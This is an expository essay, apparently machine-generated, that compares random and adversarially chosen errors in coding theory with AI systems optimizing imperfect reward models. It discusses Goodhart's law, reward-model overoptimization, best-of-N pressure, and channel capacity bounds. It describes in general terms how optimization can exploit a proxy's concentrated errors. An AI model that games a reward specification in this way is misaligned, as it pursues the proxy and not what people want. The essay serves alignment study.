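# Random noise, chosen errors, and the optimization of imperfect reward specifications

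## What do a noisy channel and an imperfect specification have in common?

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much information a message holds and how to communicate it accurately through equipment that introduces errors. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. In both fields, someone has something definite to convey, the means of conveying it introduces mistakes, and the receiving system has only the flawed version to work from.

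In communication, the harm done by errors depends on whether they are random or chosen, as well as on how many there are. A channel that corrupts bits at random can carry much more information than one on which an opponent chooses the same number of bits to corrupt. Something similar may be true of AI systems. A specification of what people want can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead to bad results when a powerful system optimizes it, if the optimization leads to the places where the specification is wrong.

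### Sending a message through noise

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the paper that founded information theory, divides a communication system into five parts. A source produces a message, and a transmitter, or encoder, turns it into a signal. The signal crosses a channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message for the destination, the person or machine it is meant for. Noise enters along the way, and Shannon treated it as "a chance variable". He set aside distortion, which always changes the same signal in the same way, because a receiver can often reverse a known change.

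The simplest noisy channel, called the binary symmetric channel, flips each bit with probability *p*, regardless of the message or what happens to the other bits. Here *p* is the error fraction, and errors that arise this way are random noise.

A code is a rule by which the encoder adds redundancy to a message so that the decoder can infer the message despite noise. MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) starts with a crude code that sends every bit three times and has the decoder take a majority vote. If the channel flips 10% of bits, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens about 3% of the time. The repetition lowers the rate, the number of message bits per transmitted bit, to 1/3. Reducing the error probability to 10⁻¹⁵, roughly what a disk drive needs, takes about sixty copies of each bit, which lowers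 the rate to 1/60.

Codes that spread the redundancy over a block do better. The (7,4) Hamming code turns four message bits into seven, a rate of 4/7, and any two of its sixteen valid strings differ in at least three positions. If noise flips one bit, the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, so the decoder recovers the message.

With the repetition code, near-perfect reliability requires giving up nearly all of the rate. Shannon proved that other codes can avoid this. Every channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. At any rate below capacity, some codes make a decoding error as unlikely as one likes, provided the blocks are long enough.

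His own small example shows how to calculate it. A line carries 1,000 bits a second and flips 1% of them. It is tempting to subtract the ten or so wrong bits and credit the line with 990. That is too generous, since the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. (On a line that flips half of all bits the output has nothing to do with the input, yet subtraction would still give 500.) The proper deduction is the information it would take to point out the flips. Among *n* transmitted bits with a share *p* flipped, there are about 2 to the power *n*H(*p*) possible patterns of flips, where

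H(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

is the binary entropy function. Singling out the actual pattern therefore takes H(*p*) bits for every bit sent. H(0.01) is 0.081, so the line loses 81 bits a second and transmits 919. In general the capacity of the binary symmetric channel is 1 − H(*p*). At *p* = 0.1 that comes to about 0.53, so codes exist that beat threefold repetition on both rate and reliability. At *p* = 0.5 it is zero.

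The Hamming code's guarantee depends only on the number of flips, so the code corrects any one flip in a block of seven bits, even if an opponent chooses it. Shannon's theorem guarantees that decoding almost never fails when the flips are random, so it doesn't apply if an opponent chooses them.

### From what people want to a reward model

A specification is whatever sets an AI system's aim, such as a reward function, a set of tests, or written instructions. V is the true value, meaning what the people concerned actually want, and U is the proxy, the imperfect stand-in that the system optimizes. The error is U − V, so the proxy overrates an outcome when the error is positive.

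Learned reward models are the most closely studied example. Chatbot developers would like to optimize something like the helpfulness of each answer, but having people check every answer carefully is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to train a model to predict people's judgements and optimize its predictions instead. The title refers to an adage from economics, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

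The training goes in stages. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better answer in each pair. The developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, to those choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

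P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developers train a policy, the model that will answer users, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so a reward model has no natural zero, and U − V means nothing until both scores share a scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) dealt with this by shifting each reward model so that the policy's answers before optimization scored 0 on average. The error therefore averages zero on those answers, even if U is wrong about particular ones.

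V is harder to measure than U because nobody can observe it directly. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. With V defined as the gold score, they could measure the error on any answer. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Gao and colleagues name as the design's main limitation that it leaves out the errors people make when they pick an answer that only looks better.

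Even with perfect judges, the proxy would not be exact. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper on misspecified rewards, states that a reward learned from data "always has some error".

An imperfect specification resembles a noisy channel in which what people want is the message, their comparisons are the signal, labelling and fitting add the noise, and the policy receives U in place of V. The parallel is loose, though. In a channel, the sender and receiver agree on a code in advance, and the receiver only has to recover the message. A policy does not reconstruct V; training pushes it towards high U. The errors also differ, because all flipped bits are equally wrong, whereas a proxy can be slightly off on most answers and far off on a few.

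### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

How much the errors matter depends on how far the policy has moved. Its starting point is the base distribution, the range of answers, with their probabilities, that the system would give before any optimization against the proxy. Optimization makes some of those answers more likely and others less. Optimization pressure is the size of that shift, and the usual measure of it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

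KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = average over answers *y* drawn from *q* of log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

Here *p* is the base distribution, not the error fraction of a channel, and *q* is the optimized distribution. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under *q* than under *p*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's post describes a special case in which the optimized system draws answers from *p* until one falls in a chosen set, then gives that answer. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under *p*, or about 4.6 nats for a set with a probability of 1%.

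Developers often include this measure in the training objective to limit optimization pressure. They maximize the average of the proxy score U, minus a constant β times the KL divergence from the base model. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(U/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β means more pressure.

A cruder way of optimizing needs no training at all. In best-of-N, one draws N answers from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its pressure follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by proxy score and let *u* be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over *u*. The best of N has density N*u*^(N−1), because all the other draws must fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(N*u*^(N−1)) under that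 density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log *u*. That last average equals −1/N. So

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The right-hand column below uses OpenAI's special case to show how rare a set of answers would have to be to give the same number of nats as each value.

| N | Pressure in nats | Same cost as keeping only a set with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1 in 37 |
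| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 in 368 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 22,000 |

Optimization pressure grows only with the logarithm of N, so best-of-N is a mild form of optimization. The last row shows the largest N that Gao and colleagues tried.

For years papers quoted the formula as an exact equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, best-of-N can at most make the better one certain. The KL divergence is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The calculation with *u* assumed a smooth spread of answers, so it fails when the same answer appears repeatedly among the N draws. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the likeliest single answer is far below 1. That may well be true for long pieces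 of free text, but it is not true for yes-or-no questions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as a bound, and Aouad and colleagues call it the conventional scale for best-of-N.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a policy against a reward model, needs far more KL than best-of-N to make the same progress, and they advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. A policy can drift far in ways unrelated to the score, or change its behaviour a great deal through a small, targeted shift.

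### Random tests and optimized answers

People usually check a specification on randomly drawn cases and report an average. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of their comparisons, 10,000 pairs, and measured how well each proxy predicted the gold model's choices on them. This is a sensible test, and it resembles Shannon's treatment of a channel because both consider random cases and describe what happens on average.

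Such a test with 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 answers. If they come from the base distribution, about twenty of them will fall in the top thousandth of proxy scores for their prompts, which is where the answer chosen by best-of-1,000 typically falls. For best-of-60,000 the matching region is the top sixty-thousandth, where the expected number of test answers is one third. The proxy may be as accurate there as anywhere else, but the average over the 20,000 answers would look much the same if it were not.

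The computer scientist Richard Lipton drew a related distinction between channels in *Worst Case Complexity* (2009). He called a channel "dumb" if it flips a coin for each bit, and a "genius" if it can read the entire transmission and take as long as it needs before choosing which bits to corrupt. He thought that much real noise was neither, and that guarantees for coin-flipping channels were too weak while guarantees against geniuses were too demanding. A system that optimizes a flawed proxy also falls somewhere on that scale. Its answers are not a random sample, but it need not have been given the task of finding the proxy's worst mistakes. Its position on the scale determines how much of a guarantee established on random cases still holds under optimization.

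## How much less can be sent when an adversary chooses the errors?

The two ends of Lipton's scale match the two oldest models in coding theory. In Shannon's model, the binary symmetric channel flips bits at random, and the decoder's chance of a mistake only has to approach zero as blocks get longer. In Richard Hamming's model, from 1950, an opponent who knows the code sees the whole codeword (the transmitted string) and then chooses up to *pn* of its *n* bits to flip, and the decoder must still recover the message every time.

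The number of errors is essentially the same in both models, since random noise also flips about *pn* bits of a long block. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels*, point out that a few rare error patterns may defeat a code that usually corrects the same number of random errors. Such a code is acceptable in Shannon's model, which tolerates rare failures, but not in Hamming's, which requires the code to correct every allowed pattern.

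Hamming's conditions are about as harsh as possible. The opponent sees everything, the sender and receiver share no secret, and the decoder must name one message rather than a short list. Relaxing these conditions can raise the rate, sometimes all the way to Shannon's capacity. *Codes for Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that for several real communication systems, Shannon's view may be too optimistic and Hamming's too pessimistic. The extremes are still a good starting point because they show how much the placement of errors can matter.

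### Why random flips leave so much room

A counting argument explains why codes can get close to Shannon's capacity of 1 − H(*p*). A random code of rate *R* has 2^(*nR*) codewords, chosen uniformly at random from the 2^*n* strings of length *n*. The channel flips about *pn* bits of the transmitted codeword, so the decoder looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in about *pn* positions.

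About 2^(*n*H(*p*)) strings lie at that distance, so any particular wrong codeword has a chance of roughly 2^(*n*H(*p*)) / 2^*n* of being one of them. With 2^(*nR*) wrong codewords to worry about, the chance that at least one of them causes confusion is no more than about

2^(*n*(*R* + H(*p*) − 1)).

If *R* is below 1 − H(*p*), the exponent is negative and the chance approaches zero as *n* grows. This chance is an average over random codes, so at least one code does at least as well.

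H(*p*) reaches 1 only at *p* = 1/2, so the capacity is positive for every smaller *p*. Even if the channel flips 40% of the bits, the capacity is about 0.03, so the sender can still get the message through by transmitting around 34 bits for each message bit.

A randomly chosen code of this kind usually contains some pairs of codewords that differ in relatively few positions. Random noise rarely causes one codeword in such a pair to be mistaken for the other, because it would have to flip about half of those particular positions, but an adversary can flip them deliberately.

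### Keeping codewords apart

Suppose two codewords differ in *d* positions, where *d* is even and no more than 2*pn*. The sender transmits one of them, and the opponent flips half of the *d* positions. The other codeword, with the other half flipped, would have produced the same string, so any decoding rule will be wrong for one of the two messages.

Now suppose instead that every two codewords differ in more than 2*pn* positions. After at most *pn* flips, the received string is within *pn* of the right codeword and therefore more than *pn* from every other one, so choosing the nearest codeword always works. Correcting every pattern of *pn* flips is equivalent to keeping all codewords more than 2*pn* apart. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (Guruswami and Smith, 2009) also states this equivalence. Hamming's communication problem becomes the geometric problem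 of how many strings of *n* bits one can choose if every pair must be that far apart.

A greedy procedure gives a lower bound. Pick any string as a codeword and cross out every string within distance 2*pn* of it. Pick any string that is left, cross out its neighbours, and continue until nothing remains. If 2*p* is below 1/2, each step crosses out at most about 2^(*n*H(2*p*)) strings. The procedure therefore lasts for at least about 2^*n* / 2^(*n*H(2*p*)) steps, and the resulting code has a rate of at least

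1 − H(2*p*).

This is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. It has H(2*p*) where Shannon's formula has H(*p*), because no two codewords can now be within distance 2*pn* of each other, whereas with random noise the decoder only had to search at radius *pn*. At *p* = 0.11, the random-noise capacity is 0.50 and the Gilbert–Varshamov rate is 0.24.

Gilbert proved the existence of such codes in 1952, and Varshamov showed in 1957 that they can be linear, meaning that adding two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, always gives a codeword. *Tracing AG Codes* (2025) describes the long effort since then to construct good codes explicitly. The greedy procedure is impractical because, with blocks of 1,000 bits, it would have to go through 2^1000 strings.

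For binary codes, nobody has improved the rate in the formula. Jiang and Vardy increased the guaranteed number of codewords by a factor of order *n* in 2004, and *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) claims a gain of that order for linear codes. But multiplying the number of codewords by *n* adds only log₂(*n*)/*n* to the rate, which is about 0.00002 for a block of a million bits.

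### Where the rate falls to zero

With only two messages, an adversary needs as many errors as random noise does to defeat the code. The sender can use 000…0 and 111…1, which differ in every position, and a majority vote recovers the message whenever fewer than half the symbols are wrong. With more messages, the codewords can't all be that far apart, and Plotkin's 1960 bound limits the minimum distance between them.

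Write the *M* codewords one under another and look at a single column. If *k* of the codewords have a 1 there, then *k*(*M* − *k*) pairs disagree in that column, which is at most *M*²/4. Add this up over all *n* columns and divide by the number of pairs, *M*(*M* − 1)/2. The average distance between two codewords is at most

(*n*/2) × *M*/(*M* − 1).

The smallest distance can't exceed the average, and it has to be more than 2*pn*. So the code can work only if

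*p* < *M* / (4(*M* − 1)).

| Number of messages | Chosen flips: the code can survive any share below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 2/7, or about 0.286 |
| 16 | 4/15, or about 0.267 |
| 1,024 | about 0.2502 |

Codes exist that reach these limits. For four messages, take two data bits *a* and *b* and send *a*, *b* and their sum, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The codewords are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and every two of them differ in two of the three positions. Repeating the three bits *m* times gives a block of 3*m* bits in which codewords differ in 2*m* positions, so the decoder can correct any *m* − 1 flips, just under a third of the block. For any larger power of two, the sender transmits the sum of every group of one or more data bits. The rate falls sharply as messages are added. Ten data bits, or 1,024 messages, need 1,023 transmitted bits.

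Random flips impose no such limit. For any fixed number of messages, a long enough block makes communication reliable at every *p* below 1/2.

When *p* is above 1/4, Plotkin's inequality can be rearranged as *M* < 4*p*/(4*p* − 1). If an opponent may flip 26% of the bits, the sender has fewer than 26 possible messages, however long the block is, so the rate goes to zero as the block grows. At exactly 1/4, the number of messages can still grow, but only to about *n*, and log₂(*n*)/*n* also goes to zero. Shannon's channel still has a capacity of 0.19 at *p* = 1/4.

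The same argument limits the rate for smaller *p*. Two codewords that share their first (1 − 4*p*)*n* bits must differ in more than half of the remaining 4*pn*, so only a few codewords can share the same beginning. The number of codewords is then little more than the number of possible beginnings, and the rate is at most 1 − 4*p*. This limit is weak when errors are few. Langberg, Jaggi and Dey (2009) calculated in *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels* that 1 − 4*p* drops below the random capacity only once *p* passes about 0.156.

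### The unknown capacity in between

When an adversary can flip up to a fraction *p* of the bits, nobody knows the highest rate of reliable communication for *p* between 0 and 1/4. It can't exceed Shannon's capacity. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*: the adversary could ignore the codeword and flip bits at random, slightly less often than *p* allows, which reproduces Shannon's channel.

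The best rate against chosen errors is strictly lower than the capacity for random errors at every error fraction in this range. Take *p* = 0.11, where codewords must differ in more than 22% of positions. Alrabiah and Guruswami show that any code with that much distance still delivers whole messages over a channel that flips up to about 12.6% of bits at random, with a chance of success that does not shrink as blocks get longer. At rates above a random channel's capacity, every code's chance of success goes to zero as blocks get longer. So the rate can be no higher than the capacity at 12.6%, which is 0.45, compared with 0.50 at 11%. This limit is an old one, due to Elias and Bassalygo, but Alrabiah and Guruswami got stronger limits by applying the same reasoning to channels with quantum outputs.

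The strongest general upper bound comes from a method that Delsarte published in 1973. The method uses only the number of pairs of codewords at each distance. For any code, these numbers satisfy known linear inequalities, so the largest total that the inequalities permit is an upper limit on the code's size. McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch used this method in 1977 to prove a bound that nobody beat for almost fifty years.

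In August 2026 two groups improved on the MRRW bound at about the same time. Alrabiah and Guruswami used channels, and OpenAI published a proof that came from an internal model, according to Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026) in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*. As Barg (2026) explains in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, the old argument can be written so that it assigns each codeword a single direction in a large vector space and counts how many fit, while both new arguments assign each codeword a whole subspace. Gay and colleagues improved the result again. Then, in October, Salmon (2026) calculated the exact limit of Delsarte's method in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, so further progress on the upper bound will need a different method.

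The gains were small. At *p* = 0.125 the upper limit fell from 0.354 to 0.350, while the Gilbert–Varshamov lower limit is 0.189. The table compares the capacity under random errors with the best lower and upper limits for chosen errors. The upper limits are Salmon's, and the value at *p* = 0.11 comes from evaluating his formula.

| Error fraction *p* | Random flips: capacity | Chosen flips: at least | Chosen flips: at most |
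|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.831 | 0.714 | 0.825 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.693 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.414 |
| 0.175 | 0.331 | 0.066 | 0.157 |
| 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

When errors are rare, the proven loss in rate from facing an adversary instead of random noise is small. At 2.5% errors, it could be as little as 0.006 or as much as 0.117. The proven loss grows quickly as errors increase, and at 17.5% an adversary removes at least half of the rate achievable under random noise. The remaining uncertainty is large when measured in number of messages. At 11% errors, the best code with 1,000-bit blocks has between 2^240 and 2^414 codewords, ignoring corrections that matter less as blocks grow.

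Alrabiah and Guruswami identify a question about random noise that would settle part of this. If every linear code in which any two codewords differ in at least a share δ of positions could correct random flips at any rate below δ, then the Gilbert–Varshamov formula would be exact for linear codes. For δ = 0.22, the best general guarantee so far covers random flips only up to 12.6%, rather than 22%.

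### When bits go missing

An erasure is a milder kind of error because the receiver gets a blank in place of the bit and so knows which positions are missing. If the channel erases each bit at random with probability *p*, the capacity is 1 − *p*, the share of bits that arrive.

An opponent who chooses the erasures can erase every position where two codewords differ, so the receiver can't tell them apart. The codewords must therefore differ in more than *pn* positions, which is half the distance that flips require. With this distance, Plotkin's argument limits the rate to 1 − 2*p*. Suresh, Ruzomberka and colleagues, in *Capacity and Coding Schemes for Binary Stochastic-Adversarial Channels with Feedback Snooping*, give 1 − 2*p* as the exact capacity against an opponent who sees each bit only as the sender transmits it. An opponent who sees the whole codeword in advance can do at least as much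 damage.

When 30% of bits are erased, the achievable rate is 0.7 if the erasures are random and at most 0.4 if an adversary chooses them. At 50%, the rates are 0.5 and zero. The adversary lowers the rate even though every bit that arrives is correct.

### Spreading and concentrating the same errors

The repetition code is wasteful, but it makes the effect of where the errors fall easy to calculate. Suppose the sender transmits 101 copies of each data bit, and the channel flips 10% of the transmitted bits.

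If the flips are random, a group receives about 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The vote goes wrong only if at least 51 of the 101 copies flip, and the probability of that is

Σ (from *j* = 51 to 101) C(101, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(101−*j*) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴,

where C(101, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* copies out of 101. Even in a message of a thousand data bits, the worst-hit group would typically receive about 21 flips, which is nowhere near 51.

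An opponent can flip the same 10% of the bits, but chooses which ones. With five data bits, the sender transmits 505 bits and the opponent can flip 50, one too few to overturn a majority vote. With six data bits, the sender transmits 606 bits and the opponent can flip 60. The opponent can then flip 51 copies of one data bit, which is certain to corrupt it.

The distance argument gives the same threshold. Two messages that differ in a single data bit have codewords that differ in 101 positions. To guarantee correction, this distance has to be more than twice the number of flips, and 101 is more than 2 × 50 but less than 2 × 60. Adding data bits lets the opponent flip more bits but doesn't increase the distance.

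For a thousand data bits, the opponent can flip 10,100 of the 101,000 transmitted bits, which is enough to corrupt 198 data bits. Random noise flips about the same number of transmitted bits, but the expected number of corrupted data bits is around 10⁻²¹.

The Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees that some codes of rate 0.28 can correct flips in 10% of the transmitted bits, wherever the adversary places them. These codes use fewer than four transmitted bits per data bit. The repetition code uses 101 and still fails, because each data bit is protected only by its own small group of positions, which the adversary can target. A good code makes every data bit depend on positions throughout the block, so the adversary cannot destroy one by attacking a small group.

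More sophisticated codes can have the same weakness. A concatenated code cuts the message into short pieces, protects each piece with a small inner code, and ties the pieces together with a larger outer code. These codes reach Shannon's capacity with efficient decoding. Smith (2009), in *What can cryptography do for coding theory?*, notes that they work poorly against worst-case errors, because an adversary can concentrate the errors in some of the pieces. Natural noise that arrives in bursts also concentrates errors this way.

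In all these examples, the random and adversarial channels make the same number of errors, but the adversary does more damage by concentrating them. Counting flipped bits would give an error rate of 10% for either channel. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons likewise measures how many errors it makes, not how concentrated they are.

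## What matters more, the number of errors or what the adversary knows?

The adversary who defeated the repetition code needed to know only which positions carried copies of the same data bit, and did not have to see the message. Better codes have no fixed set of vulnerable positions, so an adversary needs information about the particular string the sender transmits. The damage from the same fraction of errors can then vary widely with how much of that string the adversary sees.

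To compare adversaries, coding theorists use the arbitrarily varying channel, a framework that Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian proposed in 1960. For each symbol *x* the sender transmits, the adversary picks a state *s*, and *x* and *s* determine the probability W(*y*|*x*,*s*) of each output *y*. For bit flips, *s* is 0 or 1, the output is *x* + *s* with 1 + 1 counting as 0, and the adversary may pick 1 at most *pn* times in a block of *n* bits. All adversaries know the code. They differ in what else they know, which Dey and colleagues call the jammer's view in their 2024 survey.

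| Adversary | What the adversary has seen when choosing whether to flip bit *t* |
|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing of the transmitted string |
| Delayed | The bits up to some earlier point |
| Causal | Every bit up to and including bit *t* |
| Myopic | A noisy copy of the whole string |
| Omniscient | The whole string |

### Errors placed blindly

An oblivious adversary can study the code for as long as it likes and then commit to any pattern of flips, including long bursts. The capacity is still 1 − H(*p*), the same as for random noise, for every *p* up to 1/2. Concentrating the errors therefore does not hurt the best codes unless the adversary can also match the errors to the transmitted string.

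The reason is close to the counting argument for random noise. If the pattern of flips is fixed before the code is drawn at random, the received string has no special relation to any of the wrong codewords, so the chance of confusion is the same as for random noise. The hard part is finding a single code that handles all of the roughly 2^(*n*H(*p*)) patterns. Csiszár and Narayan proved that such codes exist, and in 2009 Guruswami and Smith constructed explicit ones with fast encoding and decoding.

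This result holds only if the adversary is oblivious, meaning it doesn't know the codeword. If the encoder always turns a message into the same codeword, an adversary who knows the message also knows the codeword. One remedy is to require only that decoding succeeds for most messages, which amounts to assuming that the message is random and unknown to the adversary. The other is stochastic encoding, in which the sender picks at random from many codewords for each message. Decoding then works with high probability for every message, and the receiver does not need to know which codeword the sender picked. Linear codes fail under either remedy, because a pattern of flips that confuses the receiver about one codeword does so for all of them.

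Above *p* = 1/2, a blind adversary can prevent communication by imitation. The adversary chooses a legitimate codeword *x′* and uses it as the pattern of flips, so that the receiver gets *x* + *x′*. The receiver would have got the same string if the sender had transmitted *x′* and the adversary had chosen *x*, and so cannot tell which codeword came from the sender. Coding theorists call a channel symmetrizable if the adversary has a rule U for choosing states that makes this work, meaning that for all *x*, *x′* and *y*

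Σₛ U(*s*|*x′*) W(*y*|*x*,*s*) = Σₛ U(*s*|*x*) W(*y*|*x′*,*s*).

If the adversary can imitate a codeword within its error limit, the capacity is zero. Ordinary binary codewords are about half ones, so imitating one takes about *n*/2 bit flips, and a limit of *pn* flips with *p* < 1/2 rules this out.

The protection disappears if the sender is allowed too few ones. *Sliding Window Adversarial Channels* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which at most a share *w* of the transmitted bits may be ones, for example because sending a one takes energy. If *w* is no larger than *p*, the adversary can copy any codeword and the capacity is zero. When *w* and *p* are both 0.1, random flips of 10% of the bits would still allow a rate of 0.21.

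### The value of the current bit

*A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (Chen, Jaggi and Langberg, 2014) reports that if the adversary sees the transmission after a delay of any fixed fraction of the block length *n*, however small, the capacity stays at 1 − H(*p*). The paper adds that the proof also works for much shorter delays, which grow only as a power of log *n*.

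For erasures, delaying the adversary's view by one bit is enough to raise the capacity from 1 − 2*p* to 1 − *p*, the value for random erasures. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2016) proved this in *The benefit of a 1-bit jump-start, and the necessity of stochastic encoding* for an adversary that sees each bit only after deciding whether to erase it.

The sender gets this higher rate by adding noise. An adversary who has worked out the message can try to make the receiver suspect a different one by erasing every later position where the two codewords differ. With a deterministic code, a one-bit delay does not prevent this attack, because knowing the message reveals all the bits still to come. Dey and colleagues proved that, even with the delay, deterministic codes cannot achieve a rate above 1 − 2*p*.

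In their scheme, the sender therefore flips a few bits at random. The code divides the positions into groups, differently for each message, and the sender flips bits in each group with a different small probability. A block of about a million bits has five groups, with probabilities from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 64. If the adversary erases every position where the original codewords differ, the remaining positions still contain some of the sender's flips, and their frequencies fit the groups of the true message better than those of the false one. A delayed adversary must decide whether to erase each bit before learning whether the sender flipped it. Without the delay, the adversary could erase the sender's flips too, with few extra erasures.

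An adversary can benefit from seeing the current bit even if it sees nothing else. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) describes such an adversary. Before the transmission, it picks a random codeword. Whenever the sender's bit differs from the corresponding bit of that codeword, the adversary flips the sender's bit with probability 1/2. The received string is then about halfway between the two codewords, and the receiver cannot tell which one the sender transmitted.

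Two codewords typically differ in about half of their positions, so this attack needs about *n*/4 flips, half as many as blind imitation. No code has a positive rate against it when *p* is above 1/4. At *p* = 0.3, an adversary who sees every bit except the most recent ones leaves a capacity of 0.119, while one who sees only the current bit reduces it to zero. Chen and colleagues concluded more generally that knowing the current bit is critical for pushing the capacity well below the random-noise value.

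### The causal adversary's best attack

A causal adversary sees past bits as well as the current one, and can use them to do damage with fewer than *n*/4 flips. *The Capacity of Online (Causal) q-ary Error-Erasure Channels* (Chen, Jaggi and Langberg, 2016) describes the optimal attack, "babble-and-push". The adversary babbles during the first part of the block, flipping bits at random. It then finds the codewords the receiver would still consider possible, picks one, and pushes the rest of the transmission halfway towards it, as in the attack that uses only the current bit.

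Suppose the adversary spends *p̄n* flips on babbling and keeps (*p* − *p̄*)*n* for pushing. Over a stretch of 4(*p* − *p̄*)*n* bits, two codewords typically differ in at most about half the positions, by Plotkin's argument, and the adversary has to flip half of those. So the saved flips are just enough for a stretch of that length. Babbling covers the rest of the block, a share α = 1 − 4(*p* − *p̄*), in which the receiver faces random noise with error fraction *p̄*/α. If the sender's rate is higher than this part of the block can carry, many codewords are still possible when the pushing starts, and the attack works. The adversary chooses *p̄* to make the limit as low as possible, which gives

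C(*p*) = min over *p̄* between 0 and *p* of α(1 − H(*p̄*/α)).

Chen and colleagues constructed codes that achieve this rate, so it is the exact capacity for *p* below 1/4, and the capacity is zero for *p* of 1/4 or more. In their codes, the sender divides the block into short chunks and uses fresh private randomness in each, so even an adversary who has worked out the message cannot predict the next chunk. Zhang, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *The Capacity of Causal Adversarial Channels*, extended the result to every channel with finite alphabets whose output is determined by the transmitted symbol and the state. This restriction matters because the adversary has to know what the receiver received to find the codewords that are still possible.

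Shaltiel and Silbak (2020) note in *Explicit Uniquely Decodable Codes for Space Bounded Channels That Achieve List-Decoding Capacity* that the causal capacity equals 1 − H(*p*) until *p* reaches about 0.0804. Up to that point, babbling is the best attack, and the adversary gains nothing from seeing the transmission. Beyond it, minimizing over *p̄* gives a straight line, C(*p*) ≈ 0.879(1 − 4*p*).

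When *p* = 0.175 and the block has 1,000 bits, the adversary babbles for the first 442 bits, using about 36 flips. Two codewords differ in about 279 of the remaining 558 positions, and pushing halfway from one to the other takes the other 139 flips. The table compares the resulting capacities with the previous section's limits for an omniscient adversary.

| Error fraction *p* | Oblivious or delayed | Causal | Omniscient |
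|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.531 to 0.693 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.240 to 0.414 |
| 0.175 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.066 to 0.157 |
| 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.088 | 0.007 to 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

We can measure the effect of an adversary's knowledge by finding the rate of random errors that would do the same damage. At *p* = 0.11, a causal adversary does as much damage as random noise that flips 11.3% of the bits, while an omniscient adversary does as much as random noise somewhere between 14% and 22%. At *p* = 0.225, the causal adversary is equivalent to random noise at 33%. When errors are rare, knowledge of the present adds little damage, and the loss comes from seeing the future. Chen and colleagues showed that letting the adversary see ahead by a small share of the block barely changes the capacity.

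These comparisons are specific to binary channels. If the alphabet is at least as large as the block length and an adversary may erase a share *p* of the symbols, the capacity is 1 − *p* regardless of what the adversary knows. If the adversary substitutes wrong symbols instead, the capacity is 1 − 2*p* whether the adversary is causal or omniscient.

### A blurred view of everything

A myopic adversary sees a noisy version of the whole codeword before acting. In the survey, Dey and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on how the adversary's view compares with the receiver's. The adversary is much more powerful if it can learn more about the codeword than the receiver eventually will.

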